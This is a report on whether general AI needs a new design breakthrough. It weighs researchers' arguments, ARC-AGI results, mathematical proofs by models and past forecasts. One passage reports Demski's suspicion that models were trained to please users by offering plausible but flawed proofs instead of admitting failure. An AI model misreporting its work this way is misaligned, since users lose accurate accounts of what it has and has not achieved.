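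Running the rule backwards checks whether someone holds the sceptical values. A person who accepts those values and whose forecast today is 10% must also accept that they would have said 35% before finding out whether there had been a breakthrough, and about 60% if they had found out that there had been one. Someone who would raise their forecast only from 10% to 15% after a successor to the transformer appeared does not hold those values. Their low forecast must come from something else, such as a belief that many breakthroughs are missing or that development takes decades.

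### Absence amid fast progress

Anyone who observes that a breakthrough is missing also observes other evidence. A palaeontologist who fails to find an intermediate fossil usually finds other fossils in the same rock, and has to take those into account too. Since 2017, AI has gone nine years without a new dominant architecture, but it has also improved enormously.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of AI ability. For each measure, it fitted several curves to past results, including a straight line and one that steepens over time, and compared how well they predicted results left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. Reasoning training isn't a design breakthrough under the working definition, so progress sped up without one.

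If AI had made no progress since 2017, the lack of a new design would suggest that researchers had reached the transformer's limits and had nothing to replace it with. When progress is fast, the lack of a new design may also mean that the transformer has not yet needed replacing. Researchers also have less reason to look for a new design while the old one keeps improving.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that progress as fast as that of recent years had a 60% chance of happening in futures where refinement alone leads to general AI by 2031, and a 30% chance in all others. If there is no breakthrough, the moderate forecaster's estimate rises from 30% to 36% when progress is fast and falls to 21% when it is slow. The sceptic's estimates in the same two cases are 10% and 7%. Fast progress makes little difference to the sceptic, who thought from the start that refinement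 would almost never be enough.

Sceptics can fairly object to the 60% and 30%. If the measures mostly cover abilities that language models were always going to acquire, fast progress on them is about as likely whether general AI is five years away or fifty, and the forecast should stay close to what it was after accounting for the missing breakthrough. A measure of the ability that sceptics think is missing, such as learning new work from a few examples, would be a better guide. Many people who start at 30% also do so because AI has improved so fast, so adjusting their forecast for that progress may count it twice.

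Growth in the field could even make the lack of a breakthrough stronger evidence that a new design is hard to find. Davidson used an estimate that the number of AI researchers grows by 11% a year. If that growth had continued, about 60% of all AI research ever done would have taken place in the past nine years. Failing to find a successor to the transformer after that much research would be good evidence if everyone had been looking for one. But researchers who spent those years refining transformers were working on a design they already had, so their results are little guide to what other designs might offer.

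## The case that current designs lack something essential

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives one of the most careful defences of premise 1, that general AI needs a design breakthrough nobody has yet made, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 written debate with Abram Demski. Both have worked on AI safety. Benson-Tilsen set out the same view in a 2023 essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He uses "AGI" in a more demanding sense than most people do, to mean a mind that figures out how to figure things out and can then change the world as much as humanity has.

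### The ideas a mind may need

Benson-Tilsen thinks a strong mind probably needs several algorithmic ideas, meaning general methods of learning and thinking. Evolution found them by testing an enormous number of brains over a very long time and keeping those that grew into competent animals. People have found some too, such as search and gradient descent (the procedure that shifts a network's weights towards smaller errors), but he thinks the list is short and not very impressive. Hardware doesn't supply the missing ideas by itself, just as a pile of steel isn't by itself a bridge. Since nobody has strong evidence that the list is complete, he concludes that we should be very unsure when general AI will arrive and spread the probability over many decades. In 2025 he gave the leading companies' current work less than a 4% chance of producing it by 2030.

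The obvious objection is that language models already do much that once seemed to require a strong mind. He replies that people draw the wrong conclusion from what the models write. When a person talks fluently about an advanced branch of mathematics, we can safely infer that they would recognise the same structure in a new setting, and could alter it and work out what follows. He thinks this inference fails for language models because training has fitted them to tasks that are short, easy to score and well supplied with examples. On his account, a model's concepts are fixed when training ends, so it can combine them in new ways but can't reshape them to fit a new situation as people do.

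He calls the ability he thinks is missing "originary" learning. Children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is, and only then attach the word "chair" to the idea. A language model gets both the idea and the word from text people have written. An originary idea can be new only to the learner, as a chair is to a child, so his claim is as much about ordinary learning as about genius.

Benson-Tilsen also says that people impressed by language models should draw a second lesson, that the tasks needed less general intelligence than everyone had thought. That is sometimes true, as it was with chess. But someone who draws this lesson after every success can never discover that a model has general intelligence. The claim is testable only if he says in advance which tasks do require it. He comes close when he describes the neglected tasks as slow, hard to score and short of examples. In Epoch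 AI's trials of its own daily work, models did worst on open-ended tasks, which is roughly what he would predict.

### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

Benson-Tilsen compares general AI to a bridge, which can't hold weight merely because nothing is stopping it, since somebody has to know how to build it. He is responding to a claim he often hears, that researchers have removed the obstacles between AI systems and general AI, so it could come at any time.

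He grants that people can sometimes make things work without understanding them. Animal breeders improved their herds for centuries while knowing almost nothing about genes, but they started with animals that evolution had already made to work, whereas training starts with a network that has no such inheritance. Another version of the argument is that so many people are trying to build general AI that somebody will supply whatever is missing. He accepts that this may happen eventually, but the argument assumes that something is still missing, so it can't show that we already have what we need.

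The comparison with breeding helps Benson-Tilsen less than it seems to. A language model starts with random weights, but pretraining then exposes it to a large part of what people have written, which is also a store of things that work. He answers that the writing leaves out the important part. Mathematicians publish the finished proof and omit the false starts, half-formed ideas and small habits of judgement that led them to it. This was a strong point about models that only imitated text, but it is weaker for models that have had reasoning training. These models produce their own false starts, and the training strengthens whatever kinds of reasoning lead to right answers, even if nobody has written that reasoning down.

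Other people name one missing ingredient. He has heard them propose memory, continual learning (in which a model goes on learning after its release), self-play, and AI systems that do AI research. He warns that one example of an ingredient may not be its most powerful form. In self-play, a program improves by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did to master chess and Go. The competition among animals, or among children at play, is far richer than a board game against a copy of oneself. This weakens the argument that most of the work is done because self-play supplies unlimited data and evolution was a kind of self-play. He also doubts that continual learning would be enough. He thinks a model that kept training with today's methods would still need far too much data to learn each new concept.

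This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that general AI will follow as soon as some paper on memory appears. It doesn't show that many ingredients are missing. Benson-Tilsen says he believes ideas are missing, though "not super strongly", and that he has almost no idea how much more understanding is needed.

### Other researchers who expect something new

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said something similar. In a January 2026 interview in Davos, he said that "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", probably in continual learning, memory, more efficient use of context (the text a model can take into account at one time), and long-term reasoning and planning (Kantrowitz 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*). He allowed that scaling up existing ideas might be enough, but if pushed he would bet against it. He defined general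 AI strictly, as having every human cognitive ability, including the creativity of an Einstein or a Picasso, as well as physical skill. He put it five to ten years away, between 2031 and 2036.

His forecast then changed quickly. According to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026), he said in April that general AI was very likely within five years, in June that it would take three to five, and in October two to three. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* reported in May that he expected it around 2030 and was increasingly confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

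It is less clear whether he changed his mind about the breakthroughs. In June, 新浪网's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026) quoted him as saying that long contexts would not solve long-term intelligence, because agents also had to consolidate and retain what they learned. In October, 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) noted that his company still had several technical limits to overcome. If he still thinks a breakthrough or two is missing, he must expect researchers to find and apply them within about three years, so he accepts something like premise 1 but rejects the rest of the argument. If he no longer thinks so, he no longer supports premise 1 either.

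Yann LeCun is one of three other well-known researchers who have argued more firmly that current designs lack something essential. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to build "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in an abstract description of the world instead of predicting the next word. He regards language models as useful but a dead end toward human-level intelligence. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that he disagreed, and that large pretrained models would certainly be a key component of general AI, though perhaps not the only one.

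Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, said in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn what a person would say, not what would happen, and that they have no goal in the world to check themselves against. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to overtake language models. People often cite Sutton on the other side, because his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that general methods that exploit computing power beat methods that rely on human expertise. Some readers concluded that only computing power matters, but Benson-Tilsen points out in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that this doesn't follow, because somebody still has to invent the general methods.

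In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever announced a new age of research and said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but would probably have a less successful career than a gifted student who practised for 100. He guessed that a system able to learn as people do was five to twenty years away.

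The best-known evidence about wider opinion is a survey published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In it, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds were from universities and about a fifth from corporate research. They chose to take part, so they may not represent the field, and university researchers have less experience of training the largest models.

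The survey's wording is a bigger problem. Reasoning models were only about six months old when the results came out, and respondents could differ over whether reasoning training was a current approach. Anyone who expected general AI to need one more training method could also answer "unlikely", although a new training method isn't a design breakthrough as defined here. The survey is good evidence that in early 2025 most of these researchers thought bigger models alone would not be enough. It doesn't show how many thought a new architecture was necessary, or what they think after the results of 2026.

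### The case that current methods are enough

In 2025, Demski agreed with much of Benson-Tilsen's description of language models, but gave powerful general AI a 60% chance within five years. His main reason was that AI companies had twice changed their methods when the old ones reached a limit. A model that only imitates text can be only about as good as the people who wrote it. In 2022, training on human feedback raised that limit, because people can recognise a better answer than they could write. From 2024, reasoning training raised it again for any problem whose answer a program can check, because no person has to judge the answer. Demski pointed out that both changes had come within four years, and he expected more.

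Both changes were new training methods. If two or three more like them would be enough for general AI, premise 1 is false, even though general AI would still have needed new ideas. Benson-Tilsen could accept this history but deny that it is a guide to what comes next, because he thinks that the companies are not working on the hard ideas at all and that working faster on something else doesn't help.

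A member of the audience at their live debate objected that Demski suggested a repair for each weakness a sceptic named, but there might be many more that nobody had named yet. Demski compared fixing weaknesses as they appear to whack-a-mole. He thought missing one might be fatal in AI safety, but a company trying to make AI more capable can try again. The models also don't need every human ability before they become useful at removing the remaining weaknesses.

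This reply works well if the weaknesses are separate and visible, because developers can usually fix a weakness once they have a test to train against. The reply works less well if the weaknesses share a cause that each fix hides but doesn't remove. Benson-Tilsen thinks they do, and expects systems to perform more and more tasks while remaining almost as uncreative as before.

Demski also thought that models were already slightly creative. He cited an experiment in which a model trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write the function's code. For example, a model that had seen 2 give 7 and 5 give 13 might write "double the number and add 3". Benson-Tilsen replied that the model already had the ideas of doubling and adding and had only attached them to a new name, which he considers the easy part.

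Leaders of AI companies have made bolder statements. Sam Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it, although he has also bet that there is a better architecture than the transformer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in a February 2026 interview with Patel that continual learning might not be a barrier, because pretraining, reinforcement learning and long contexts could together do most of what people want from it. By October, Hassabis saw difficult problems ahead but no insurmountable ones, according to The Paper (澎湃新闻).

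These people know more than almost anyone about what their unreleased models can do. They also raise money from investors who want to hear that general AI is close. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that nobody should turn AGI into "a marketing term for commercial gain", and thought it reasonable to ask why a company on the verge of AGI would sell advertisements. But the sceptics have interests too. LeCun and Sutskever both run companies that make sense mainly if the leading laboratories are missing something. In the Kantrowitz interview, Hassabis also presented the possible need for new ideas as an advantage for DeepMind, because of its large research staff. The systems' capabilities are better evidence than any of these statements.

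### Originality and the mathematics of 2026

In 2025 Demski found that when he asked language models to prove a new theorem, they usually produced a plausible argument containing a basic logical error. Newer versions made errors that were harder to spot. He suspected that training had taught the models to please the user rather than admit defeat, and that developers could fix this. Benson-Tilsen saw a deeper problem, a lack of creativity.

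Demski's diagnosis has held up better. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. These results contradict the claim that such systems fail as soon as a problem differs from the textbook.

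But proving a theorem that someone else has stated doesn't necessarily require a new concept. A smaller result from earlier in 2026 is more informative, because experts described in detail where the idea came from. A set of whole numbers is "primitive" if none of them divides another, so {4, 6, 9} is primitive and {3, 6} is not. In 1966 Paul Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi made a conjecture about primitive sets of large numbers. Jared Lichtman, a leading expert on such sets, had worked on it for years before GPT-5.4 Pro proved it in an autonomous run.

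Since a 1935 paper by Erdős, everyone working on such problems had begun by translating them into the language of probability. The model instead kept a standard tool of number theory, the von Mangoldt function Λ, which equals the logarithm of *p* when a number is a power of a prime *p*, and zero otherwise. The values of Λ at all the divisors of a number *n* add up to the logarithm of *n*. For 12, the divisors with nonzero values are 2, 3 and 4, and their values are log 2, log 3 and log 2, which add up to log 12. Dividing each by log 12 gives 0.28, 0.44 and 0.28, which add up to 1. They can therefore serve as the probabilities in a random walk from one number to another, and a method based on such walks leads to the proof.

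Lichtman compared the model's proof to a new chess opening that players had overlooked because of their taste and habits. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, thought it had revealed a closer link between two areas of mathematics than anyone had made explicit. They and several colleagues then developed the proof's method further, with more help from AI. They used it to prove a second conjecture, which dated from 1966, and to shorten the proof of a result on which Lichtman had spent four years. Even so, Lichtman apparently preferred to call the model's proof clever rather than original.

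Both sides can cite this result. The function and the basic facts about it were over a century old, so the model combined existing concepts, which Benson-Tilsen always said it could do. But specialists had missed this combination for about ninety years, and it gave them a method they went on to use. Much highly regarded human mathematics is no more original. If language models can do this without originating concepts, a system could do nearly all cognitive work while originating very few.

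Hassabis sets the bar higher. In January he told Kantrowitz that solving any number of Erdős's problems was far from true invention, and that proposing a breakthrough conjecture was much harder than proving one. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test". In the version he described early in 2026, developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Nobody has reported a model passing it. Hardly any human could pass it either, so a model that fails it could still be general AI under this report's definition, though not under Hassabis's.

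### Learning an unfamiliar game

Benson-Tilsen's claim is mainly about how anyone learns what a chair is, so a test of learning something unfamiliar is more relevant to it than a famous theorem. The ARC Prize Foundation publishes such tests, using puzzles that are easy for people and unlike anything in a model's training. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In late 2025, the foundation wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI" (ARC Prize, 2025).

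Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small computer games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the games are played and scored. At each step, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted moves, but is not told the rules or the aim. The score compares the number of moves the player takes on each level with the number taken by people who had never seen the game. A model gets 100% only if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline. The test therefore measures how much experience a model needs, and many sceptics think language models need too much.

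Early results on ARC-AGI-3 strongly favoured the sceptics. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes an analysis of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both scored below 1%. By July the best official score was still under 8%. But in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. The latest scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

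| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In July, OpenAI found that changing two settings alone tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model writes. With the new settings, the software also keeps the model's earlier reasoning and condenses it when it gets too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but Sol finished all six levels with the new settings. Some of the apparent inability to learn was therefore caused by software that discarded the model's reasoning.

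The way the models learned also changed. In July, Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games without changing any model's weights. They supplied the method through a harness that made the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that had happened so far, and use it to plan moves. By September, ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and developed its own shorthand for keeping track of them. Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

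This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model's concepts can't grow to fit a new situation. Benson-Tilsen could reply that the model already had the basic notions the games are built from, such as objects and numbers, but so did the human players. A better objection is that developers had months to train their models on similar games, which would make the test games more familiar. ARC Prize prevents memorisation by keeping the games for its official scores out of general circulation, but practice on similar games could still help. The games are also small and give quick feedback, unlike most new jobs. The foundation is preparing a harder test, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, which Faisal says will require models to create genuinely new ideas.

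### Few examples and lasting memory

The test before this one, ARC-AGI-2, uses static puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of pictures and must find the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new picture. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports a top score of 24% in the 2025 competition. Faisal reports that the 2026 winner reached 91.25%. Entrants have to run their systems offline on modest hardware, so they can't use the largest commercial models.

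Most of these systems rely on models already trained on a vast amount of text, so they don't show that a transformer can learn from little data overall. Vakde tested this in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* by training a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, for an hour and a half on one gaming chip. It solved 44% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first and easiest ARC test, but only 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that every concept needed in the test puzzles appears in the training puzzles.

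Demski relied on similar evidence about language. Entrants in the BabyLM Challenge train models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter by the early teens. He reported that with some changes to the architecture, and more passes through the same text, such models had reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. Benson-Tilsen questioned the relevance of this, since GPT-2 is much worse than current models. But GPT-2 was trained on billions of words, so the newer models needed at most a few hundredths as much text. Transformers can therefore learn from much less data than developers usually give them. They still need more than people do, since a thirteen-year-old who has encountered about 100 million words understands far more than GPT-2 did. A child also sees, touches and moves, which makes the comparison less exact but probably doesn't account for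 the whole difference.

The weakness that has changed least is that the models don't keep what they learn. GPT-6 Astra's weights are the same after a game as before it. In January, Hassabis told Kantrowitz that ideally a model would change as it is used, but that nobody had "cracked" how to do this. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned continually, but only in games, and he didn't know whether its methods would work in the messier real world.

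Developers can get part of the benefit by letting a model keep notes in files. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3 using an open-source model on a single chip. Its agents tried a few moves at a time and recorded the rules they had confirmed, the guesses they had ruled out, and any scripts worth reusing. These records were still available after the model's context filled up. No weights were trained on the test games. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component.

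Files may be enough for facts and procedures, but it is less clear that they can replace practice, which makes a person better at a job in ways that are hard to write down. A new employee's notes from the first year are useful to a successor but don't make the successor equally good. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle this, because each game ends long before such practice would matter. The best test would follow a model through months of real work and measure whether it made fewer mistakes at the end than at the beginning.

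If files turn out not to be enough, developers will need a way to update the weights during use without damaging what the model already knows. Hassabis would probably call that a breakthrough, but it could be a new training method for a transformer, which would leave premise 1 false. Benson-Tilsen makes a deeper claim, that the whole way these models form concepts is wrong. If true, it would make the premise true, but the results of 2026 have weakened this claim more than any of the others.

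## What became of abilities once said to need a new design

Sceptics have named many abilities that they said AI could not acquire without a new kind of design. Some of these claims are now old enough to check, so they offer a rough test of premise 1. An ability that AI has since acquired supports the premise only if it came from a new architecture or a new field of method, because more computing power, more data and new training methods all leave the basic design in place.

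Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, listed the missing breakthroughs in an interview, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*. He said AI still needed real understanding of language, the ability to direct its own thinking, cumulative learning of concepts and theories, and planning over long time scales. He thought the last was the most important. His 2019 book *Human Compatible* has a similar list.

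### Language and common sense

People once expected that programmers would have to build the connection between words and meanings into a machine. In an excerpt from his book *The God Test*, Robert Wright points out that nobody did this for language models (Fortune, 2026). They start without anything like a dictionary and develop a way of representing meaning as they learn to predict the next word. They now handle language so well that Russell's first item is hard to defend, unless "real" understanding is something no test of behaviour could detect. The transformer was two years old when Russell's book came out, so this ability needed no later architecture.

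In 2020, Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI's GPT-2 had shown the limits of learning from text. He had collected simple questions about everyday situations that the model got wrong. Astral Codex Ten quotes him calling GPT-2 "a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis", the idea that a mind can start as a blank slate, and adding that "so far it has failed".

The blog's author, Scott Alexander, later gave the same questions to an advanced version of GPT-3 in *My Bet*. One was how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. For each question, he also tried a similar new one, in case OpenAI had corrected Marcus's examples by hand. The newer model did much better. It was about 100 times as large as GPT-2, but OpenAI had probably also trained it to follow instructions, so size may not explain all of the improvement.

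In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus writes that the problem was always the lack of a robust model of how events unfold, not the particular questions, and that he stands by this "100% even today". He may be right about the deeper problem, but his evidence for it was that models failed those questions, and once a model can answer them he needs other evidence.

### The first ARC test

François Chollet introduced the first ARC test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). The test contains 1,000 puzzles, each with about three worked examples, in the format that ARC-AGI-2 later used. He wrote that they did not seem approachable "by any existing machine learning technique (including Deep Learning)". He expected a solution to come from program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that turns each example's input into its output. Researchers would first write a programming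 language with basic notions such as objects, counting and symmetry built in, a step Chollet considered critical to general AI. He warned that his claims were highly speculative and might prove entirely wrong, especially if the puzzles had shortcuts that required no intelligence.

For five years, the results supported him. The scores below come from different sets of hidden puzzles, so small differences mean little.

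| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – |
| 2024 | o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | up to 32% | – |
| 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet inside a search program | 53% | – |
| December 2024 | Best competition entry | 55.5% | – |
| December 2024 | o3, 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | $26 |
| December 2024 | o3, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | $4,560 |
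| Early 2026 | Three leading models combined | 94.5% | $11.40 |

Four years of mostly making models bigger had raised scores by five percentage points, but other methods did better. Kowatek's *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* describes how the researcher Jeremy Berman reached 53% by combining an ordinary language model with a code interpreter and a procedure that imitates natural selection. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reported that competition entrants had raised their best score from 33% to 55.5% in a year. Some used neural networks to guide a search for programs, and others continued training a network during the test. The test was still unbeaten on 5 December 2024.

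Fifteen days later, Chollet announced the o3 results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Like o1, o3 wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. The published totals work out to about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both the cheap and expensive runs, so the extra money bought more attempts rather than longer ones. The expensive run made about 170 times as many attempts and scored 12 points higher.

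Chollet called o3 a "genuine breakthrough". In his view, an ordinary language model stores millions of small programs and retrieves whichever one fits the request, so it fails when none of them fits. He thought o3 could combine the stored pieces into a new program, written in English instead of code. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of reasoning while a second model judged which were promising. He argued that no amount of extra computing would have got these scores out of GPT-4, and that o3's improvement proved that "architecture is everything".

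Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, gave a simpler account on the day the company announced o3. He wrote that o1 was just a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and that o3 came from doing more of that training. Chollet had said he could only speculate about how o3 worked. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which had learned to reason at length without a search guided by a second model. If o3 worked in much the same way, Chollet was right that bigger models alone were not enough, but the missing idea was a training method and had little to do with architecture.

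The test may also have measured less than Chollet had hoped. OpenAI had trained o3 on three quarters of the public training puzzles, which the rules allowed, but people do well without practice. Trying huge numbers of candidate programs could score up to 50%, and a combination of cheap competition entries scored 81% on one set of puzzles, so shortcuts of the kind he had warned about did exist. o3 still failed some puzzles that people find easy, and Chollet expected it to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2.

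That second test, ARC-AGI-2, did not stay hard for much longer. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes a system that has three leading language models write programs to solve each puzzle, runs the programs to check them, and uses other models to rank the results. It scored 72.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 94.5% on the first test, where it cost one four-hundredth as much per puzzle as o3's best run. Program synthesis was useful, as Chollet had predicted, but general-purpose language models wrote the programs, and nobody had to build in the basic notions first.

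### Long tasks and discoveries

In an early 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun said that even the most intelligent systems had less common sense than a house cat. He also said he had no idea how to get machines to learn to plan at several levels of detail. Someone moving house, for example, first picks a week, then books a van, and much later works out how to get the sofa through the door.

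The following year, he argued in talks that language models could not give reliable long answers without a major redesign. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* explains that a language model is autoregressive, meaning that it repeatedly applies the same fixed function to choose the next token. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an answer of 10,000 tokens would be right about once in 22,000 tries.

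The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Reasoning training makes models more likely to check their steps and backtrack. o3 solved most of its puzzles with attempts that averaged 56,000 tokens, which would have been practically impossible if one token in 1,000 had caused an unrecoverable error. Harnesses also help, because a model that can run its own code can detect when the code fails.

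METR measures the length of tasks a model can handle by how long they would take a skilled person. By April 2026, the best model could complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Such tasks require a good deal of planning, but they don't test the plans Russell and LeCun also had in mind, which people carry out over months or years.

In March 2025, LeCun said that language models could not make scientific discoveries, according to a summary of Big Technology Podcast's *Why Can't AI Make Its Own Discoveries?* (2025). He thought they could only retrieve and repeat what they had absorbed, and that discovery also requires asking new questions. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics. People had posed nearly all of those problems, so his claim that models can't ask new questions has held up better than his claim that they can't answer them. Mathematics also suits reasoning training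 unusually well because its answers can be checked.

### Eight claims compared

| Claim that an ability was missing | What has happened | Main cause | Does the claim still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2019: real understanding of language | Models read and write well enough for much professional work | Larger models, more text, human feedback | Hardly |
| Russell, 2019: directing one's own thinking | Models check their work and abandon approaches that fail | Reasoning training | Mostly not |
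| Russell, 2019: cumulative learning | Models can keep notes, but their weights stay the same | Longer contexts, harnesses | Largely |
| Chollet, 2019: the first ARC test | Scores rose from 0% to 94.5% | Reasoning training, more attempts, harnesses | No |
| Marcus, 2020: common sense from text alone | A version of GPT-3 handled his examples much better | Larger models, probably human feedback | Not for his examples |
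| LeCun, 2022: planning at several levels | Models complete tasks lasting several hours | Reasoning training, harnesses | For much longer plans |
| LeCun, 2022: learning to drive in about 20 hours | Driverless taxis exist, but needed far more practice | – | Yes |
| LeCun, 2025: scientific discovery | AI has solved hundreds of open mathematical problems | Reasoning training, larger models | Partly |

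None of these abilities came from a new architecture, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. But only two of them, language and common sense, came mainly from making models bigger. The sceptics were often right that scaling alone would not be enough, but they overestimated how different the solution would have to be.

The two claims that have held up best are both about learning from experience. In 2022, LeCun asked why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours when a machine can't do so with millions of hours of simulated practice. Two years later, in an interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he added that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in one go. The definition of general AI used here covers only cognitive work, which excludes housework but still includes learning from few examples, since a new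 employee also has to pick things up quickly.

LeCun argues that children learn how the world works mostly by watching it. A machine might do the same by predicting what happens next in a video, but in 2022 he said that nobody had really succeeded at this. A network that predicts text can give a probability to every word in a list of perhaps 100,000, but it can't list every possible next scene in a video. He proposed the kind of world model his company now works on, which leaves out unpredictable details. He held the same view of language models in April 2026, according to Brown University (2026).

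### Forecasts that were too early or too late

People who saw no need for a breakthrough have also been wrong. In 1973 Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, hoped that progress in chess would lead to a broad range of abilities, and Chollet cited this hope as a warning about his own claims. Computers beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the methods they used led to very little else. This is probably the best historical support for premise 1, because researchers made steady progress on a hard problem and still needed a different kind of method to get closer to general ability.

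More recent optimists mostly got the timing wrong. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within about five years. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) reports that he has since admitted his mistake about jobs. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions and counted four as misses, including Hinton's. The other three were that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

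Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), which compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd found that company leaders were a little too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months.

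He included his own mistakes. In 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard math test, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. He predicted 23% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% a year earlier. He did better on METR's measure of task length, expecting six-hour tasks by the end of 2026 when most forecasters expected three-hour tasks. His revenue forecast of $225 billion a year for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most others correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

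The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Marcus had called former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's forecast of such progress "pure fantasy".

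But forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI checked a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%. The median was also about right on most other tests. The main exception was a cybersecurity test, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 points. AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that, by their main measure, AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted speed. They later revised this to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70–90%.

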